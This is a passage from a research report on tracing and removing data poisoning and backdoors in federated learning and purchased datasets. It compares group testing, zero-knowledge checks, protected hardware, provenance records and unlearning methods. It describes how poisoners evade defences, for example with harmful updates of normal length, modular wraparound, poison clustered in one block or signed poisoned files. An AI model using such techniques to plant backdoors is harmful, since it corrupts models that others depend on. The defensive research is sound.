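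How much this matters depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after combining the updates, an investigator can still use the originals, provided the server kept them. If clients add it before sending, every stored update is noisy. Suppose hospital C's updates raise its influence score by 0.20 in every round, and the noise in each update has a standard deviation of 1. With a slope of 0.4, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.4 per round. After R rounds, C's score is 0.20·R and the noise is 0.4·√R, so

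signal / noise = 0.20·R / (0.4·√R) = 0.5·√R

In this invented example, the signal is half the size of the noise after one round and five times the size of the noise after 100 rounds. An investigator could therefore still trace a persistent attacker, but not one who attacked in only a few rounds. If the system combines noise with secure aggregation, there are no individual scores to recover, however many rounds the server stores.

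It also matters whether the guarantee covers a single patient or a whole hospital. If it covers one patient's scan, a hospital that poisons hundreds of scans can still have a large effect on the model. If it covers a hospital, it limits both the harm one hospital can do and the evidence of that harm. With only twelve hospitals, this protection requires a lot of noise, which may make the model less useful.

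### Testing overlapping groups

The server could receive sums of updates over smaller groups of clients instead of one sum over all of them. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) adapts group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Suppose four clients form the groups {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. The server tests each group's combined model, and only the first two fail. The two passing groups clear clients 1, 3 and 4, which leaves client 2 as the attacker. If clients 1 and 3 had both attacked, all four groups would have failed, and FedGT would have flagged all four clients.

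Tests can be wrong, so for each client, FedGT compares how likely the test results would be if the client were malicious with how likely they would be if it were honest. It assumes that each test is wrong 5% of the time.

The server learns more from group sums than from a single sum, and a poor choice of groups can reveal every client's update. If the three clients with the updates 2, 5 and 20 formed the groups {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,1}, the server would learn the sums 7, 25 and 22 and could calculate client 1's update as (7 + 22 − 25)/2 = 2. The four groups above don't allow this, because every combination of their sums mixes at least two clients. But if the server removed client 2 and then asked for the sum of clients 1, 3 and 4 from the same round, it could subtract the sum for {3,4} and expose client 1. To prevent this, the server would have to wait for new updates before asking for a sum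 without client 2.

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. This gave each client the privacy of a sum over four clients instead of 15, and roughly doubled the communication in the one round with group tests. The server tested the groups on 100 labelled images of its own. The attackers labelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, or melanomas as harmless moles in ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. The table shows the results with five malicious clients, in per cent. "Attack" is the share of horses or melanomas that the final model mislabelled as the attackers wanted.

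| Method | CIFAR-10: attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Skin images: attack | Skin images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
| FedGT, flagging clients by probability | 5.3 | 76.5 | 17.7 | 54.9 |
| FedGT, flagging an estimated number of clients | 18.6 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| Removing exactly the attackers | 3.7 | 80.5 | 20.0 | 61.0 |

On CIFAR-10, where every client had similar data, the first version of FedGT did almost as well as a server that knew which clients were attackers. On the skin images it did better than that server against the attack, because it also removed some honest clients whose unusual data led the model to mistake melanomas for moles. Even without any attackers, the undefended model made this mistake with about 26% of melanomas. The model's overall accuracy dropped when FedGT removed these clients. An investigator who relied on this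 method would accuse innocent hospitals. Almost 20% of the group tests on skin images gave the wrong result.

These tests also check for mistakes on ordinary images, so they would probably miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. After an incident, an investigator could instead test stored group models on the image that the final model got wrong. Xhemrishi and colleagues say that their framework works with any test, but they didn't try this one. The groups they chose can cope with up to five attackers among 15 clients, but even then there is a chance of up to 20% that every group contains an attacker.

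### Checking an update without seeing it

A client can also prove that its update obeys a rule without revealing the update. *EIFFeL* (2021) presents a system that supports arbitrary checks and excludes updates that fail them from the sum. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained an MNIST model as accurate as one trained without poisoning, taking 2.4 seconds per round. The server receives the sum and can identify which updates failed, but someone still has to choose a rule that separates harmful updates from honest ones.

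*PINE* (2023) describes a faster check of a single rule, a limit on the length of the update. It requires two servers that don't share what they know. A client with the update (3, 4) might send (10, −6) to one server and (−7, 10) to the other. Each share looks random, but together they add up to the update. The client also sends a proof that the sum of the squares is within the limit:

3² + 4² = 25 ≤ 30

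The servers learn only that the update passed. If the client multiplied the update by ten, the sum would be 2,500 and the update would fail.

The exactness of this check matters because an earlier protocol could, for some settings, accept updates 50 times longer than the limit. Attackers could also exploit the way servers calculate, using numbers that return to zero at a certain value. If that value were 101, the squared length of the update (10, 1), which is 101, would count as zero. PINE also checks for this.

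However, an update of (−3, −4) also has a squared length of 25, although it pushes the model in the opposite direction. A limit on length catches an attacker who enlarges an update, as hospital C did, but not one who sends a harmful update of normal size, as most of the scaling attackers did in the experiments by Jia and colleagues.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) checks more than an update's length. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without seeing each other's inputs, to test one client's model on other clients' private data. Under attacks designed to get past the defences, SLVR did up to 50% better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. It was tested against attacks that make the whole model worse, so it is unclear whether it would catch a backdoor, whose trigger is unlikely to appear in any other hospital's scans.

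Servers can also run existing defences on hidden updates, but the calculations are slow. A private version of FLAME, which compares clients with one another, needed about four hours (14,840 seconds) for one round with 32 clients. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes such filtering much faster by comparing compressed versions of the updates. The two servers learn which clients the filter rejected, which is a useful record for an investigator. However, the record shows only which clients looked different, and FLAME failed against most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 even with every update visible.

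### Linking faults before naming anyone

Some networks are also meant to hide who took part in a round, so the server can't tell whether three rejected updates came from three clients or from one. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds a two-stage method for finding out. The method builds on PINE and detects two faults: failing the length check and submitting more than one update in the same round.

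Each client registers once and keeps a secret number u. From it the system derives three labels, which nobody can feasibly turn back into u:

- **A pseudonym for the round**, bᵘ. The base b changes every round, so the pseudonym exposes two submissions in one round but doesn't link a client's rounds to one another.
- **A tracing handle**, gᵘ. The base g is fixed, so the handle stays the same, but each submission contains it only in encrypted form.
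- **A directory handle**, (gᵘ)ᵏ. The organisation that registered the client stores it next to the client's name. Calculating it from the tracing handle requires another secret, k.

After a confirmed fault, enough members of a tracing committee must cooperate to decrypt the tracing handle. A public log can then count the faults from the same unknown client. A second committee, whose members share k, can calculate the directory handle and have the client's name looked up only when the count reaches an agreed number. If that number is three, a hospital whose software accidentally sends one oversized update stays anonymous.

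The extra time and data are small. On one laptop processor, creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking it took 3.01, or 1.86 per submission when checked in batches of 1,000. Each submission grew by 1,248 bytes, and each of the two stages of opening took less than 4.3 milliseconds. These figures exclude PINE's own calculations, the network and the training.

Mishra and colleagues state that VeilFL does not address harmful updates that stay within the permitted length. An attacker could send such updates for 500 rounds without a fault, while a hospital with a software error could be identified after three. VeilFL never opens accepted submissions, so it would not help an investigator find out who planted a backdoor discovered months later.

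The evidence is also stronger for a double submission than for a failed length check. Anyone can confirm from the public log that a client submitted twice. For a failed length check, the log contains only the two servers' signatures, and an outsider can't repeat the check without the private messages. The result is therefore only as trustworthy as the servers, which the researchers assume follow the protocol and don't collude. They also don't consider clients that register under several identities.

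### Aggregation inside protected hardware

Another option is to process individual updates in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read. Clients first verify which program is running there, then send it their encrypted updates. The program decrypts them and releases only the combined model. In principle, it could also run any defence or tracing tool that needs individual updates.

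But the operator still controls what goes in and can restart the program from an earlier state. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show how this exposes a client. Suppose the program averages the updates 2, 5 and 20 and releases the result, 9. The operator resets it, withholds client 3's message and gets an average of 3.5. Client 3's update is then

3 × 9 − 2 × 3.5 = 20

DIST-FL spreads the work over several protected servers, which record each round in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The servers also compare which updates they have received, so a dishonest one can't leave out a client without being noticed. This gives investigators a reliable record of the rounds. In tests with up to 3,400 clients, training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 on a single protected server, and reached nearly the same accuracy.

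Wu and colleagues assume that a majority of servers is honest, and they leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. They also say that standard robust aggregation inside the hardware can readily neutralise malicious clients, but this is doubtful because such rules often failed in experiments by Jia and colleagues.

*DIST-FL*'s ledger keeps only the encrypted combined model, so it contains no evidence against any one client. *DIST-FL* also reports that when the ledger recorded every client's update, a round with a 13.1-megabyte model took 142 seconds, 14 times as long as on a single protected server. Most of the extra time comes from sending every update to all the servers.

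To keep evidence for later use, the servers could put each encrypted update in ordinary storage and record only its hash, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change. After an incident, a committee could release the key to a verified tracing program inside the protected hardware. The program would report the clients' influence scores without showing anyone the updates, and an outside expert could rerun it to repeat the calculation. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues have tested this arrangement, though their systems contain most of the necessary parts.

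### Privacy and accountability

There is a strong case for putting privacy first in medicine. Patients whose scans train a model have usually done nothing to deserve the risk of exposure, and they can't take their data back once it has leaked. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues say that the law often prohibits exposing individual updates in regulated settings. Even if an attacker reconstructs a record from the summed updates, secure aggregation makes it difficult to tell which hospital the record came from. Anyone who broke into a store of individual updates kept for investigators would not face that obstacle.

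People who want accountability also want to protect patients. If a poisoned model labels sick people as healthy and nobody can find the source, the network must either shut the model down or keep using it despite the risk. Choi and colleagues point out that the server cannot verify an update under secure aggregation, and Xhemrishi and colleagues say that secure aggregation hides attackers. A hospital also has less reason to check its own data if it knows that nobody can trace its updates.

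Secure aggregation protects clients from the server by hiding their individual updates. Tracing protects everyone from a malicious client, but it requires those updates. A hospital network may need both protections at different times, because the server needs only the sum during training and an investigator needs individual updates only after a failure. Sealed updates could satisfy both needs if the hospitals agree on who may open them, what evidence is required, and when to delete them. They must agree before training, because afterwards one of the hospitals with a vote may be the suspect.

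Storing sealed updates is much less useful when they come from phones, which often have no lasting identity. An investigator therefore loses little when these updates are hidden, and privately enforcing a limit on their length at least prevents the crudest attacks.

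## What can the records that come with a purchased dataset prove?

A company that buys training data can read every example, but it has to rely on records to learn what happened before the data arrived. These records can prove that a file hasn't changed since the vendor signed it, but not that the file was free of poison when it was signed.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a different file with that hash. If a buyer calculates the hash of a delivered file and it matches the vendor's, the file is the one the vendor hashed.

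A single hash of a whole delivery shows that something changed, but not which messages. If the vendor hashes each message separately, the buyer can find the altered ones. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for 40,000 messages takes up only 1.28 megabytes.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures prevent this with two matching keys, one that the vendor keeps secret and one that it publishes. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, the secret key is 7 and the file's hash is 4. The vendor raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

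4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. The buyer raises it to the power of 3 and divides by 33 again:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the file so that its hash was 5, the numbers wouldn't match. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers this small, so real keys of this type have hundreds of digits. The NSA recommends using newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers and relying on trusted certificate authorities to confirm whose key it is.

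A log records what happened to the data over time. In an append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so someone who altered entry 5 would also have to alter entry 6 and every entry after it. The log's owner could still do that unnoticed, unless someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash. The NSA wants developers to verify their data store before each training run and to abort the run if the check fails.

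### A poisoned file with valid papers

Suppose supplier Z, which sold 40,000 of the messages for the fraud filter, hired a labelling firm to sort them. On 3 March, a worker at that firm relabels 300 fraudulent messages containing the harmless-looking phrase as "genuine". Z hashes, signs and logs the finished file on 10 March, and the buyer checks it on 12 March. The table compares this attack with two later ones.

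| When someone changes the labels | Does the hash match? | Is the signature valid? | Is the log unbroken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 March, before Z signs** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **11 March, during delivery** | No | No | Yes |
| **14 March, on the buyer's server** | Yes, unless the buyer checks again | Yes, unless the buyer checks again | Yes |

In the first case, every check passes, but the filter still learns the backdoor. Such checks prove that the data is unchanged since signing, not that it was sound. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone accurately copies figures from an uncalibrated instrument.

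This could happen even with an honest vendor. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the published file, even if other editors remove it from the website an hour later. A hash of that file would then confirm that a buyer had received the poisoned version intact.

Signatures on models have the same weakness. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model, whose certificates are valid because the usual system issued them. After a breach like the one at Mercor, customers would also want to know whether the intruders had obtained the vendor's secret key, which would let them sign files as the vendor.

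A valid signature still helps an investigator. If the signed copy already contains the 300 relabelled messages, nobody altered them during delivery or on the buyer's server, and Z can't easily deny having supplied them.

### Where the trail breaks

The records may already be incomplete when the vendor receives the data. If Z's labelling firm subcontracts some of the work, Z's records may name only the firm. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a study of dataset and model documentation, found that datasets labelled by crowd workers tended to have less complete records (rank correlation −0.384). It suggests poor coordination and a lack of central oversight as likely reasons.

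Merging datasets creates another gap in the records. When the company combines messages from X, Y and Z, it has to record the source of each one, but removing duplicates can make these records incomplete. If Y and Z delivered the same poisoned message and the program keeps only Y's copy, Y appears to be the only source.

Many published datasets are built from earlier ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular datasets used to train language models after pretraining back through their sources. They arrived at 430 datasets with 971 links between them, and they describe these links as largely undocumented. In one dataset, open-instruct-v1, 46% of the examples were redundant because the same material had come in by more than one route.

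Even a harmless change of file format gives the data a new hash, so the vendor's signature no longer matches the file used for training. The buyer can still link that file to the signed original by keeping the original and the conversion program, because rerunning the conversion should produce the same file. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using hashes to check repeatable steps like this one and treating training separately because it isn't repeatable.

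Resale can remove even basic information about who made something. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced copyright notices from datasets to models to applications. Only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with a proper notice preserved that notice, and only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice of the model they used. Longer records are unlikely to survive where a copyright line doesn't, although a missing notice is not a sign of poisoning.

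Vendors may also withhold what they know, and Cesarano and Monperrus mention licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets and fear of legal liability as reasons. They suggest that vendors could sign limited statements about their sources without revealing the details, but such statements have no agreed format. A vendor may also change its cleaning procedure without telling anyone, so that two deliveries under the same name differ for no visible reason.

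The content of a dataset that consists of web links can change after the buyer has chosen it, for example when an attacker buys expired domains that the links point to. According to the NSA, buying enough domains for this attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image collection COYO-700M. Hashes don't help with a raw web crawl, because there is no original version to hash, and an ordinary web page may change completely between two visits.

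The same gaps make it hard to trace a dataset to the models trained on it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list them all.

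### What the record formats contain

The oldest of these formats are written descriptions. A datasheet explains why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how others should use it. A dataset card is a similar document on the page where people download the data. Croissant, a newer format, makes much of this information machine-readable. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields, 10 for basic facts and 20 for topics such as collection, labelling and limitations. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires Croissant files with all datasets submitted in 2026.

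Content credentials are signed metadata attached to an image, recording or other file. They can show who made the file, which tools they used, and how it was later edited. The NSA recommends them for tracking provenance, but quotes a warning that they don't show whether the content is true. For example, a genuine photograph of a healthy lung can have valid credentials even if it is labeled with the wrong diagnosis.

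Another group of formats comes from software, where a bill of materials lists a program's components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that an ordinary one doesn't capture the complexity of AI systems, so an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists datasets and models. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main standards for AIBOMs.

Dataset records in SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, can contain names, versions, sources and licences. SPDX's *RelationshipType* also defines a "trainedOn" link between a model and its training data. But the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset*, the pages for models and datasets, mention only two statements about licences, so a record can conform without the "trainedOn" link, which an investigator needs most.

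These rules belong to version 3.0.1. In January 2026, SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1 and warned that features might still change (SPDX, 2026). In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) says version 3.1 revises the AI and dataset sections, captures more provenance and increases the number of link types from 59 to 76.

Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made the current version of CycloneDX, 1.7, an official standard. The official example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes an invented text-to-speech model and its dataset. The dataset's entry contains a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT", but no hash. If someone replaced the data at that address, the record would still look correct.

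Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* lets users include hashes, a signature, a description of how a model was trained and notes on who supplied each piece of information, but all of these are optional. The only compulsory top-level entries are the format's name and version number.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a stricter kind of AIBOM. Every dataset, training program, settings file and finished model gets its own signed hash, and further records link them. An investigator could follow these links from a model back to the exact versions of the datasets.

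| Format | What it records | What a buyer can check | Does it tie a dataset version to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Datasheet or dataset card** | Purpose, content, collection, processing and use | Whether the answers fit the data and other documents | Not normally |
| **Content credentials** | Origin and edits of a single file | Whether the file and its metadata have changed since signing | No |
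| **SPDX 3.0.1** | Datasets, models, licences and the links between them | Hashes, if the supplier includes them | It can, but the AI and dataset rules don't demand it |
| **CycloneDX 1.7** | Datasets, models and, optionally, the training process | Hashes and a signature, if the supplier includes them | It can, but the official example identifies the data only by name and address |
| **TAIBOM** | Datasets, code, settings, models and the links between them | A signed hash for each item | Yes |

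### Checking TAIBOM's claims

Safronov and colleagues' own comparison of TAIBOM with the other formats is partly out of date or too harsh. They write that SPDX has no specific scheme for datasets and doesn't model training, but the current specification has a dataset section and the trainedOn link. They also write that CycloneDX has no systematic way to bind datasets to particular models, but its official example connects the two, though loosely. In their summary table, they list both standards as having no way to detect tampering with a dataset, although they write elsewhere in the paper that CycloneDX supports hash checks.

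TAIBOM differs from the other two standards mainly by making signed hashes part of every record. The others leave much of this to the supplier, and suppliers often skip optional fields.

TAIBOM's claim to detect data poisoning should be treated with more caution. It compares hashes and raises an alarm if a dataset differs from the signed version, so it would accept the file that Z signed on 10 March. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes trustworthy data providers, and that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure". They don't address how to withdraw a signature when someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, leaving that for later work.

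They also suggest signing only a sample of very large datasets. Suppose a vendor signs a random 1% of the blocks into which it divides a dataset, and an intruder then alters 250 documents. If each document is in a different block, the chance that the check misses all of them is

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

But if all 250 are in the same block, the chance is 99%. A careful attacker would put them together.

Whatever format links the data to a model, an outsider also can't check that link by repeating the training and comparing hashes. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different parameters. A buyer of a ready-made model therefore has to trust the developer's statement about what data it was trained on, even if the statement is signed. Special hardware could provide better evidence by certifying the training as it happens, but this doesn't yet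 exist for the largest models.

### How complete are the records?

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for AI models and datasets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined the metadata of 554,300 datasets there. All had a creation date and a date of last change, but only 12.9% listed an intended task and 10.2% listed a language. The site adds the dates itself, while someone has to fill in the other fields.

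Popular datasets have better documentation, but it is weakest on the details an investigator needs. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, a study first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four hosting sites. Very few provided more than half of the recommended information. About 92% described the examples they contained, but only 19% gave the period of collection and 8% described the people who collected the data. None explained what happened to older versions, which a buyer would need to know to reconstruct a past training set.

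Research papers document datasets somewhat better. Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers about datasets and found information for an average of 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields, or 64%. This figure is approximate because a language model filled in the fields for 500 of the papers without human review. Over 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period.

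People can also interpret the same field differently. When Arda and colleagues had specialists check who had published each dataset, the specialists agreed slightly less than would be expected by chance. Some took the publisher to be the hosting site, while others took it to be the conference or the researchers' institution. An investigator who relied on that field might contact the wrong organisation.

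The link from dataset to model is missing most often. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in their metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Even a declared name may not be traceable to a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model pages and could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset, leaving almost one in five unidentified.

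An automatically generated AIBOM won't fill these gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a common generator that copies information from a model's public page into the CycloneDX format. If the page doesn't name the training data, the AIBOM won't either. Bills of materials for ordinary software have existed for longer and still have similar problems. In one study cited by *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), only 7% of the files had every field that US guidelines treat as essential.

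The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, has compared datasets' records with their original sources. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) used legal and AI experts to trace the origins and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. A later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), found that fewer than 33% of the datasets it examined had restrictive licences, although over 80% of the content across those datasets came from sources that prohibit commercial use. Anyone who read only a dataset's own licence would often have missed restrictions set by its sources.

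All of these figures concern public material. A company that buys data can require records in the contract, so purchased datasets may be better documented, but vendors rarely publish evidence of this.

### Can't attackers fill in forms too?

The main objection to relying on these records is that a malicious vendor can complete every field and sign the result, and a careless one can copy last year's answers. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* also points out that a complete form isn't necessarily correct. Official guidance advises buyers to demand a certificate that the data is clean, but the certificate can also be wrong. Good records might even do harm if an investigator cleared a supplier because of them.

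This is a good reason not to treat records as proof of innocence, but records can still narrow a search. When Y and Z had both bought poisoned messages from one subcontractor, the company needed six training runs to implicate them. Suppose their records had named the subcontractor and marked the 6,000 messages it provided. The company could have left out those messages, 3% of the total, and trained the filter once more. If the backdoor had disappeared, the company would have had a small set of suspicious messages to examine and could have questioned the subcontractor as well as Y and Z.

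This works even if the records are false, because retraining tests them. If Z had hidden the subcontractor's part in its delivery, the company would have removed only Y's share of the poison and the backdoor would have remained. The company would then have known to look elsewhere, but it would have needed another retraining run. Hashing each message separately could also reveal messages that appear in both deliveries, regardless of what Y and Z had written about their sources.

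*Tracing the Roots* offers some evidence that imperfect records can help. Li and colleagues had language models read each dataset's documentation to identify its sources, with people checking doubtful cases. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions from Omni-Math, a mathematics test that models should not see in training. Its makers had inherited the questions from contaminated datasets further up the chain, which the researchers found by following the links. However, nobody was trying to deceive the researchers, and they knew which questions to look for, whereas an investigator looking for poison may know only one wrong answer that the model gave.

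The objection's strength depends on who poisoned the data. A labeller, a website owner or an intruder can poison a vendor's data without writing the vendor's records, so an honest vendor's records may identify them. A malicious vendor controls both the data and the records. Payment records, the hosting site's logs and the subcontractor's files may still contradict its account, but an investigator has to get them from someone other than the vendor.

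## Can a traced contribution be removed from the model?

Investigators who know whose data caused a backdoor can delete that data, but the model will still have the backdoor, because training has turned the data into parameter values and the model runs without the data itself. In the earlier example, hospital C's tenfold update moved the shared parameter from 2.0 to 1.62. The parameter would stay at 1.62 even if the network expelled C and C deleted its scans.

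After another round, the server can't undo the damage by subtracting C's contribution alone, because the honest hospitals have trained on the damaged model. Suppose a value of 2.4 fits hospital B's scans best, and B's update always covers half the remaining distance. The first round ended at 1.62, so B sends +0.39. Without C, that round would have ended at 2.13 and B would have sent only +0.135, so C's attack has distorted B's update too.

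### Starting again, wholly or in part

Retraining from scratch without the suspect source is the most thorough repair, but it also takes the most computation. Jia and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 after the edge attack, using the clients that FLForensics had cleared. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%. FLForensics had missed two of the 20 attackers, so those two took part in the retraining. They may have caused some of the remaining 5.6%, but a model trained without any attackers might also give the attacker's label to some of these odd pictures. Jia and colleagues don't report how often it would.

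Retraining means that every remaining client must repeat the original 1,500 rounds of training. Developers can avoid some of this work by going back to a version of the model saved before the attack. If the attack began just after round 900 and the server kept the model from that round, only 600 rounds need repeating. But *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server usually doesn't know when the attack began. If the attacker took part from the start, no clean version exists.

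It is easier to tell when purchased data entered the model. A company that fine-tuned a ready-made model on a supplier's messages can return to the ready-made model and repeat only the fine-tuning, without the traced messages. This fails if the backdoor was already in the ready-made model.

Developers can also prepare for removals by training several separate models and combining their answers, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. Each example goes into only one model, so removing it means retraining only that model. A company could train one model per supplier, though each would learn from less data and might be less accurate.

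The saving disappears if the poison is spread out. Suppose 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, form ten random groups of ten. The chance that a group contains no attacker is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

so on average about nine of the ten models need retraining. With one malicious hospital among twelve, in four groups of three, only one model does.

### Rebuilding from stored updates

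FedRecover, the method that Cao and colleagues introduced, repeats the training without asking the honest clients to repeat most of their work. The server starts a new model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent, using the updates it stored the first time. It can't reuse them unchanged, because clients calculated them for the poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried that, the rebuilt models did little better than guessing. FedRecover corrects each update for the difference between the two models:

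estimated update = stored update + H · (rebuilt model − original model)

H describes how the client's update changes when the model changes. Hospital B's update falls by 0.5 for every 1.0 that the parameter rises, so H is −0.5. The estimate is 0.39 − 0.5 × (2.13 − 1.62) = 0.135, which is exactly the update B would have sent.

A real model has too many parameters for the server to calculate H exactly, so the server approximates its effect by comparing stored updates with a few new ones. To stop errors from building up, clients calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. They also do so whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Excluding the rounds added for large estimates, clients calculate updates in about 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 of the 2,000 training rounds on MNIST, a reduction of 89%.

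Cao and colleagues measured a saving of 88% in a test where 40 of 100 clients were malicious. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 1%, and the rebuilt model misread 7% of digits, the same as a fully retrained model. But FedRecover needs the updates from every round, whereas FLForensics worked with those from every tenth. Storing FedRecover's updates took up to 200 gigabytes in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients taking part in 100 rounds each would require 100 terabytes, even with a small image model.

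Newer methods store much less. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) uses only the models that clients sent in the last round. It sets the large weights on which malicious and honest clients differ most to zero. A few more rounds with the honest clients then restore the model's accuracy.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FAUN. It averages each detected attacker's last ten updates, then uses a small clean dataset to adjust this average to represent the worst harm the attacker might have done. The server subtracts the result from the model over ten rounds, then continues normal training with the honest clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% after retraining. The table shows a test on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious, where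 the attack originally succeeded 99.8% of the time.

| Method | Attack success | Accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |
| FedEraser, which adjusts stored updates with new training | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| Crab, a faster version of FedEraser | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |

Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover reduced clients' work by 88% compared with retraining. Zhao and colleagues found that it took longer than retraining, but they measured total time, so the two results don't contradict each other. Moving work to the server helps when the clients are phones, but twelve hospitals with decent computers might as well retrain.

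FedUP and FAUN both rely on the attackers' latest contributions to reveal what they did. This suits an attack that the server catches in progress. If an attacker planted a backdoor and then behaved well for the last 50 rounds, the stored updates would contain little to subtract.

### Removal when the updates were hidden

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that all of these methods need. Some researchers rely on the departing client instead. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), the client calculates a new update, which the system applies in reverse. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), the client sends its past contributions in encrypted form, and the server subtracts them without reading them. *EFU* (2025) hides from the server that any unlearning is taking place. These designs suit a hospital that wants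 to leave, but a malicious one could refuse to cooperate, or send a false contribution and damage the model again.

Other designs need preparation but not the attacker's help. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024), two servers each hold half of a secret record of every client's updates. Together they can calculate a model that leaves out one client, and neither server sees that client's updates unless they collude. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) groups clients into clusters and uses secure aggregation, so the server sees one sum of updates per cluster.

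*NoT* (2025) presents a method that needs no stored updates. The server reverses the sign of some of the model's weights to disrupt what it has learned, then trains it again with the remaining clients. Because the sign reversal doesn't target any one client's contribution, it can do too much damage, and Romandini and colleagues found that the model needed more rounds to recover. It can also fail to remove enough, as in *FedCARE* (2026), where a model treated this way to forget a whole class of images still recognised 54.1% of them.

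All of these methods require knowing which client to remove, which secure aggregation makes hard to find out. In a small network, the leave-one-out test used for the fraud filter's suppliers could both identify the client and produce a repaired model. The twelve hospitals would need twelve training runs, each leaving out one hospital, but could keep their updates hidden throughout. If the backdoor disappeared from only one of the new models, that model might serve as the replacement. The test could fail if the poison came from two hospitals, as it did when the poison came from two suppliers.

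### Unlearning that leaves the poison behind

FAUN's results look encouraging, but tests outside federated learning give reason for doubt. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training. None removed the poison completely. The table shows how some of the methods affected an image classifier after an untargeted attack that poisoned 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

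| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the old model to teach a new one | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Training the last layers again from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned images | 10.0% |
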